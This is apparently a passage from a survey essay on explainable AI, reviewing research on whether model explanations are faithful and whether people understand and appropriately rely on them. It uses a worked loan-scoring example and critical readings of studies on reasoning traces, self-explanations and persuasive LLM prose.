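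They illustrate this with American lenders, who must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The rule's official interpretation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by taking the difference between the applicant's score and an approved customer's, then dividing it among the possible factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the predicted risk, but neither adds anything on its own.

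| Factor | Share of the risk | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but the applicant would gain more by correcting either of the other two factors. If the figure for her use of credit were a mistake, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the letters is a reason to compare applicants with someone who only just qualified, but that it doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it.

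This explains much of the disagreement, but it also lets companies choose whichever metric makes their explanations look best. They should at least have to state and defend the metric before they report the score. The analysis also leaves out tests that alter the model itself. It would not settle a dispute between people who want an explanation of the model's behaviour and people who want one of its internal steps.

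A more direct way to check a metric is to test it on cases where researchers already know the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes editing language models so that one of two explanations for an output is known to be more faithful. The metric's "diagnosticity", a measure taken from earlier work by Chan and colleagues, is how often it scores the more faithful explanation higher.

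### Whether a simple explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be the black box itself. If so, any explanation that people can read must differ from the model somewhere. Readers usually can't tell where, so they can't safely rely on the explanation in a particular case.

Suppose the bank kept its formula secret and explained it with the rule "We refuse applicants with listed postcodes." This rule matches the model's decision for 18 of the 24 possible applicants. Someone in income band 3 with a listed postcode would expect a refusal and might not apply, although the model would have approved her.

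Rudin's argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against statements about a single decision. A short explanation of a black box must be incomplete, but it can still be true. For example, "Taking your postcode off the list would have reversed this refusal" is exactly true, even though it leaves out almost everything about the formula.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with much of Rudin's reasoning. They accept that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They expect researchers to keep finding counterexamples to any method they test, and think this search has become unproductive. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering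 questions, or faithful for some inputs and not others.

An explanation can be more faithful to the system for some inputs than for others. The postcode rule is right for all six applicants in income band 1 but for only three of the six in band 3. The overall score of 75% doesn't show this difference. An applicant who knew the score for her own band could use it to decide how far to rely on the rule. Jacovi and Goldberg leave other researchers to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness and how much is enough.

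Several philosophers reply to Rudin that science is full of useful simplifications. To explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure, physicists treat gas molecules as points that don't attract each other. Real molecules have size and do attract each other, but the explanation still helps people understand gases. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has historically not required strict fidelity to the truth. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that an explanation can give people adequate understanding of a model without matching it perfectly or computing its outputs in a similar way. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, compares simple models of black boxes to scientific models, and thinks both help people understand indirectly if they suit their users.

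This is a good reply to the claim that an explanation is useless unless it is perfectly faithful. But physicists know roughly when the simple account of gases fails, for instance at very high pressures. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which takes the philosophers' side, argues that simplified explanations keep their value provided users know where they depart from the model. Loan applicants who receive the postcode rule don't know that it fails in band 3, and the developers of a large network may not know where an explanation of it fails either.

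A good idealisation also distorts only what makes little difference to the question. Explanation A omits the one fact that decided the case, so the bank would be wrong to call it a harmless simplification. Nobody can tell whether a simplification is harmless without first finding out what made the difference, so tests of faithfulness are still necessary.

### How a faithful explanation can mislead

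Even an accurate description of what a system did can mislead people. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg examine text classifiers with two parts. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor assigns a label using only those words. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input.

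Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system classifying a review that praises a film about the history of Iran but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes on only the word "disappointed", which resembles the words people cite as reasons. The predictor then outputs "negative". It did use only "disappointed", but a reader will conclude that the system misjudged the review because of that word, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the output.

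Jacovi and Goldberg explain the mistake by distinguishing two ways people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the steps that led to a result, and social attribution adds the intentions behind them. People readily add intentions. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers attributed emotions and purposes to animated shapes. Readers of highlighted words may likewise assume that the system summarised the text before making its decision, although nobody told them so. The usual definition of faithfulness covers only the causal steps. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to be "aligned" as well, meaning that the system behaves as readers will assume it does.

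The selector could also pass on the answer in a form that readers would never notice, for example by highlighting the beginning of a text for one label and the end for another. To see whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system, it correctly guessed 69% of the decisions on film reviews (50% by chance) and 41% on news articles (25% by chance). The positions therefore contained information about the answer, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

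Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first reads the whole text and decides, then the selector picks some words, and finally the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and readers can take the highlights as evidence that supports it, but they can't assume that the highlights were the main reason for it. In the film review, "disappointed" might well pass the check while "Iran" is left out.

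Designing explanations around readers' expectations also carries a risk. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that social attribution can make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. It is safer to change the system to fit what readers will assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, or to tell readers which assumptions are wrong.

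People may also read a faithful explanation as a claim about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss scientists who train an accurate model, explain it faithfully, and conclude that nature works the same way. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model gets its results the way nature does, and improving them doesn't change this. Scientists can treat the explanation as a hypothesis, but they need other evidence to confirm it.

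### Plausibility and being understood

Many researchers nevertheless judge explanations by their plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that reported a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most for any of the twelve criteria. Researchers often calculate it as the overlap between the parts of an image that the method marks and those that a person marks.

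The paper's main objection is that people and machines decide differently, so a person's reasons can't be the correct explanation of what a machine did. Choosing explanation methods for their plausibility also makes explanations of wrong outputs more convincing, so the explanations can't help people and machines do better together than either could alone. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its user 70%, and the explanations persuade the user to accept 90% of the outputs, whether or not they are right. If she uses her own judgement for the rest, she will be right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% of the time, which is worse than the model alone.

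Jacovi and Goldberg also object on ethical grounds. Someone who asks for an explanation usually wants to understand the decision, but a system built for plausibility is designed to persuade them that the decision was correct. They compare the difference between explaining a wrong output and persuading someone that it is correct to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

The best defence of plausibility is that people can't use an explanation that makes no sense to them. The 2023 paper gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies. People can see how the label might follow if a saliency map marks parts of the insect that they use to recognise bees, but if it marks a patch of background, they can't tell what about the patch mattered. The paper accepts that plausible features are enough to make an explanation understandable.

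But people can understand an explanation without finding the stated reason convincing. They only need to see how that reason could have led to the output. If the map marks the background and a caption adds that the classifier relied on the flower, people can follow the explanation and still think that a flower is a poor reason to call an insect a bee. The defence therefore supports requiring explanations to be intelligible, but not preferring those that people agree with.

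Plausibility is useful once other tests suggest that an explanation is faithful. An implausible reason may then reveal a fault in the model, such as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow.

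## Whether people understand the explanations they are given

An explanation can be true and easy to read but still leave the reader with a wrong idea of what the system does. Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant explanation B, which gives her postcode as the reason. She feels that she understands it and advises a friend on the same street not to apply. The friend is in income band 3 and has never missed a payment, so she would have scored 6 − 0 − 4 = 2 and got the loan. The applicant was right about her own case, but she wrongly assumed that the same postcode would rule out her friend, and feeling that she understood the explanation did not help her notice the mistake.

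Researchers can measure how well someone understands a model by asking them to predict what it will do in other cases. They can measure how well someone feels they understand it with a rating scale, which is much quicker. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, argues that people's feeling of understanding often doesn't match what they actually understand, and that scientists may overestimate their understanding too.

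### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

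People rated their knowledge of mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. They overestimated this knowledge more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). The effect seems robust for everyday devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants (*It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024).

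One possible cause of the illusion of understanding is that people confuse being able to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English uses the same words for both. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up or get from an AI system. It predicts, but does not show, that the illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get.

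Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading AI explanations. They gave non-technical users a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features behind it. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. The researchers watched how users inferred the model's general behaviour from explanations of single predictions, the step that misled the loan applicant. Users rated their own understanding lower once the researchers examined it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes this fall as consistent when participants had to apply what they thought they had understood.

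People who lower their ratings of their own understanding may not have discovered a gap in it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Thinking about zips can't have shown them a gap in their knowledge of snow, so trying to explain something may just make people more modest in general. Chromik and colleagues' users might therefore have lowered their ratings even if they had understood the model fairly well. To find out how much people understand, researchers need questions with right and wrong answers.

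### Predicting what a model will do

Simulation tests provide such questions, because researchers can run the model and compare its output with each participant's prediction. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used these tests in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Each participant saw a model's price predictions for New York apartments. The models were linear formulas, like the loan formula, that used either two or eight facts about an apartment. Some participants could see how much each fact counted, while others saw only the facts and the predicted price.

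People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its prices. In Lipton's terms, the short formula was simulatable, and people could in fact simulate it. But when the model made a large mistake about an apartment's price, people who could see the workings were less able to notice and correct it than people who couldn't. The researchers tentatively suggest that the extra numbers overloaded the people who saw them.

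This result counts against the argument that readable models make faults easier to spot. People can apparently understand how a formula reaches its answer without noticing that the answer is absurd, and following the formula may even distract them from noticing. A loan officer who checks that 2 − 1 − 4 makes −3, for example, might never ask what the list of postcodes is for. But the experiment concerned faulty predictions for particular apartments. It doesn't show that people would overlook a strange rule, such as the pneumonia model's assigning a lower risk to patients with asthma.

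In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Participants predicted a classifier's outputs before and after studying explanations of other outputs, in both forward and counterfactual simulation. The researchers found clear evidence of an improvement in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the classifier's outputs on tabular data, and a method that pointed to similar cases helped in counterfactual simulation. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help.

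Other experiments have had better results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* lists studies in which saliency maps, counterfactual explanations or feature importance improved people's measured understanding, but finds no agreement on whether readable models do better than black boxes. It also describes an experiment in which seeing a model's workings improved people's measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it. People therefore don't always overrate their understanding. More generally, their ratings can vary independently of what they know, so researchers who collect only ratings can't tell whether people are overrating or underrating their understanding.

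### What an explanation leaves unsaid

Every explanation that people can read leaves something out, and readers may fill the gap without noticing. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people in Britain explanations of models that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Most participants (79%) had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers used two readable kinds of model, a decision tree and a logistic regression, to be sure that every explanation was faithful and that any misunderstanding would come from the reader.

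Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a bar chart of how important each feature was, a picture of how the prediction changed as two features varied, and a counterfactual. For each, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The first statement was about something the explanation conveyed and the second about something it didn't, so the right answer for the second was always "cannot infer".

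For the bar chart, one statement of the second kind was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart doesn't show this, because it gives the size of each feature's effect but not its direction. The mistake is easy to make. If we ignore the signs of the loan formula's weights and scale them to add up to 1, as the researchers did for the logistic regression, the weights of 2, 1 and 4 become bars of 0.29 for income, 0.14 for missed payments and 0.57 for the postcode. Most readers would assume that income helps an applicant and missed payments hurt. They would be right about this formula, but guessing the direction in this way would mislead them about asthma in the pneumonia model.

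People did well at judging statements about what some of the explanations conveyed. They were right 85% of the time for the picture, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. They did much worse on statements about what the explanations left out, answering correctly 39% of the time for counterfactuals and significantly less often for the other three kinds.

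People who correctly answered questions about what the explanation showed were more confident than people who got them wrong. The pattern reversed for questions about what the explanation left out, where people who had read something into it were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. The reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two kinds of explanation.

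Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. People found the bar chart and the picture easier to understand than the model itself, but did not over-interpret them significantly more often. The conclusion depends on the counterfactuals, which people found relatively hard but misread less. People who understood more of what the explanations conveyed were also no more likely to misread the rest. Some people may also have avoided answering "cannot infer" because they had just been given an explanation and asked a question about it. The study better supports a simpler claim, that people can understand what a faithful explanation conveys without knowing its limits.

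*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), by some of the same researchers, proposes a remedy: giving people explanations that complement each other. It argues that letting them explore a model freely may not be enough, because access to more information doesn't guarantee that they will understand it. For the loan applicant, a good pair would be explanation B and the reply "In income band 3 you would have got the loan." Both are true, and the second would have stopped her from giving her friend bad advice.

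### Predicting a language model from its self-explanations

A language model's self-explanation is ordinary prose and looks less technical than a bar chart, so readers may not suspect that it has limits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question, the answer given by GPT-4 (a model from 2023), and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The researchers wrote seven follow-ups to each of 50 original questions, using seven methods.

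With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Makes a quantity stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
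| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

According to the paper's abstract, self-explanations consistently improve people's predictions, but these figures don't support "consistently". With 100 questions of each type, chance alone could easily produce an overall gain of two percentage points. The increase in confidence is much larger and more striking. On follow-ups that reversed an assumption, participants did worse than a coin toss both with and without explanations.

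The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and had no idea what GPT-4 would answer once a condition changed. Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The paper gives this as an example of a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't determine the model's next answer.

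### Reading a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace seems to offer more than a self-explanation, because the model writes it while working towards the answer and the reader can follow it line by line. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They consider this necessary for understanding how the model used the text.

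They define influence by deletion. Let M be the next sentence that the model writes, given a question q and the sentences s₁, s₂ and so on that it has already written. An earlier sentence c influences a later sentence t if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without c)

differ in meaning. The definition excludes the sentence immediately before t, because a model that loses its last sentence can only write that sentence again.

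The researchers ran two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school arithmetic problems and got 30 traces. They set the models to always choose the most probable continuation, so that random variation couldn't change the text. Another language model scored how similar each new sentence was to the original. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less out of 10 as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with all the scores.

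From this material they made 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion. Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, and high scorers earned a bonus.

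On average they chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People spent almost a minute on a typical question, but those who took longer did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but 10 correct answers out of 25 make 40% and 11 make 44%.)

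The average hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1, well above chance, and 20.9% on traces from Qwen-3, below chance. The below-chance score means that something about the Qwen-3 questions drew people towards the wrong sentences. With only about 25 questions for each model, a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

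One of the questions concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The problem is how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The marked sentences are these:

| Option | Earlier sentence in the trace |
| --- | --- |
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | Restates the problem, including the length of each sprint |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
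| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer is C, though most readers would probably choose B because it contains the 60 metres. When C is removed, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find", which starts to plan a calculation instead of listing another fact. The model still writes the target sentence without B, presumably because the length of a sprint also appears in the original problem.

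### Whether deletion reveals reasons

The sprint question also shows why the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Deleting C changed what the model wrote next, but nobody checked whether it changed the answer. The model would very likely still have multiplied 3 × 3 × 60 and got 540. A reader who chose B because the answer depends on the 60 metres would have been marked wrong, even though the answer does depend on them.

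Sentence B also fails the deletion test, but this doesn't show that the model ignored it. The model could get the 60 metres from either the problem or sentence B, so removing only one of them makes no difference. Tests that remove features have the same difficulty when an applicant's postcode and employer are both on the bank's lists.

Other questions also suggest that the test often captures wording. In a problem about the price of glasses, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the correct answer is the trace's opening, "Okay, let's see." In a problem about a dance class, at least half the participants correctly saw that announcing a calculation of 25% of 16 influenced the later sentence where the model divides 16 by 4. Without the announcement, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25, which gives the same result. So even a correct answer could show more about how the model phrases a calculation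 than about why it reached its conclusion.

Levy and colleagues can reply that they asked participants exactly this question. They told participants to find the sentence whose removal would change the target, not the one that gave the best reason for it, and participants still did badly, even with a hint. The influence of an empty phrase may also matter in practice. If "Okay, let's see" affects whether a model checks its work, someone who reads traces to supervise models would want to know, and a normal reading wouldn't reveal it.

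The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people can't predict how these traces would continue after an edit, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the models gave their answers. A more direct test of that understanding would change or delete a sentence in the trace, let the model finish, and ask people to predict whether the final answer would be different. It would need harder problems, because both models solved all of these and may hardly have needed the trace. Levy and colleagues expect similar results in other domains, but they tested only easy arithmetic, and they leave open whether the results apply to closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

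### Whether expertise helps

Specialists can misread explanations too, not just lay people. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two common tools, SHAP and generalised additive models, which are readable models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik also thinks that even machine-learning experts have difficulty reading SHAP values, and blames charts that leave users to work out the meaning for themselves.

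Psychological research supports the same conclusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in both novices and experts. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, participants with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and the others 30%. Those who already knew about reasoning traces scored 29%, and those who didn't scored 30%. But a background in science or engineering is not expertise in language models, and the researchers didn't recruit people who study how these models generate text. Such people might have guessed that "let me break this down" affects the next few sentences.

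None of these studies gave the same test to specialists and lay people, so they can't show how much training helps. But they show that professional experience doesn't guarantee understanding, and that the form of the explanation can matter a great deal. Mostly untrained people judged 85% of statements correctly when they had a simple picture, while many of Kaur and colleagues' professionals couldn't describe the charts from their own tools. Specialists have a clear advantage over the loan applicant because they can usually run the model. A data scientist who thinks that a listed postcode always leads to a refusal can check by entering an applicant in income band 3, but she has to doubt her own reading enough to try.

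## Whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

A loan officer may understand that a model refused an applicant because of the applicant's postcode and still not know whether to overturn the refusal. A major argument for explaining AI systems is that explanations will help people make such decisions. To test this, researchers show people a set of outputs, some of them wrong, with or without explanations, and record which ones they accept.

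### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) attributes failures to badly calibrated trust, which leads people to follow bad advice (over-reliance) or ignore good advice (under-reliance).

Suppose three loan officers each review 100 of a model's decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong. An officer gets a case right by accepting a right decision or rejecting a wrong one.

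| Officer | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Notices many of the faults | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 84% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68% |

The officer who notices faults and the one who rejects at random agree with the model equally often, so we can't tell from the agreement rate which of them relies on it appropriately. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because the officer who accepts everything is more accurate than the one who rejects at random, though neither can tell right decisions from wrong ones. If an explanation made people accept 10 percentage points more of everything, their accuracy with this model would rise by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, but they would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

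Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures. Participants first answer alone, then see the system's advice and answer again. One measure is how often participants whose first answer was wrong switch to correct advice. The other is how often participants whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong.

Ratings of trust are no substitute for testing whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones, because people's opinion of a system can differ from how well they use it. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with what they believed were four different AI systems. All four used the same classifier and were right 70% of the time. On average, participants still thought the one with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

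The definition of appropriate reliance can be harsh on users because it counts following a wrong output as a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about a subject acts sensibly by following a system that is right 95% of the time, even when a particular output turns out to be wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call the stricter standard "outcome-graded" reliance and distinguish it from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the system was a good policy. Outcomes are easier to grade, since researchers know which outputs were right.

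### Experiments up to 2024

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but explaining the advice did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

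A year earlier, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had cast doubt on two easier ways of evaluating explanations: having people predict the AI's output, as in a simulation test, and asking how much they trusted or liked the system. Neither measure predicted how well people would do when they had to make the decisions themselves. Someone can learn from an explanation to predict a model's output and still not know when that output will be wrong.

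People also need to know something the system doesn't. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing people how confident a model was helped them calibrate their trust but didn't improve their decisions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) explain in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that this was because the people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Learning that the model is unsure about a case does little to help a user who is also unsure about it.

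Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, support this cautious picture. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people made better decisions with AI predictions and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and explanations made no significant difference. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and people usually did better with the AI than without it. Explanations could also help in some tasks and do harm in others, with the effects cancelling out in the average.

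### Plain and persuasive prose

Many of the earlier experiments used feature attributions, but language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such prose helps, and whether it does harm when it is meant to persuade.

The researchers recruited 320 people, in eight groups of 40. Half the groups judged whether students would pass a course, and the other half judged whether people in census records earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Some participants saw nothing else, and others also saw an explanation that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o's predictions were correct for about 67–69% of the students and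 72–76% of the census records. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, although Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow more persuasive explanations more often. The persuasive ones came close to significance (p < 0.09), and the effect was weaker for the extremely persuasive ones, which people may have found overdone.

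The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. This analysis was exploratory, and the paper shows it only in a graph, without a significance test.

The evidence that people became worse at spotting mistakes comes mainly from the exploratory comparison, because the accuracy result is weak evidence for it. If a model is right 70% of the time and explanations make people accept both right and wrong outputs 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Other exploratory results point the same way. About 30% of participants who saw the bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive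 or extremely persuasive one, but this difference wasn't significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, without becoming more accurate.

### Reasoning traces on exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who couldn't easily work out the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

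The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by another model, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A third model wrote these arguments from the question and the answer alone.

The paper reports recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. Since half the answers were wrong, these figures also give the share of wrong answers that participants accepted:

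recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the reasoning traces, this is 76.0% × 42.1 / 57.9, or about 55.3%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.4% | 7.5 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.5% | 16.5 points |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 12.6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 20.7 points |
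| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The abstract describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", and claims that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. It claims that only arguments both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures for traces don't fit this. Participants who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. A second table in the paper, with slightly different figures, shows no increase for wrong answers (54.0% with a trace, 54.2% without). Participants judged 60.4% of the answers correctly both with traces and with arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone.

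In the introduction, Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their figures, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lower with traces (41.9%) and one-sided arguments (43.9%). Their criticism fits one-sided arguments better than traces, because one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, though they raised acceptance of right answers by more.

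The significance tests don't support the claims about traces, because they compare each condition only with the arguments for and against, and never compare traces with the answer alone. People who saw the arguments for and against were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). They did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw a trace (p = 0.139) or only the answer (p = 0.156). In a simpler analysis in the same appendix, the gain in accuracy from arguments for and against could plausibly lie between −2.6 and +17.0 points. With about 25 people per condition, the experiment also can't show that traces are safe.

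Compared with traces, arguments for and against an answer lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 8 percentage points. They made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That caution helps if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, but hurts if the system is usually right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, they would have judged 73% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with arguments for and against. People would probably accept more answers, though, from a system they knew was this reliable.

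Participants were also poor judges of which explanations were informative. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although the model that wrote them hadn't seen R1's reasoning. They said the same of 56.5% of the actual traces. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, and only 36% of the time when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that R1 was right in about 55% of the cases where they found the trace helpful and 44% of the others. How good a trace seemed was therefore only weakly related to whether the answer was right, but people relied on it heavily when deciding whether to accept the answer.

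### Explanations with no basis in the system

If people accept whatever sounds reasonable, an invented explanation should persuade them about as well as a true one. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which contain no information, can affect trust about as much as real ones.

Spillner and colleagues tested "bogus explanations", which are plausible but unconnected to how the system works. Eighty people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions attributed to an AI, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Forty of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song.

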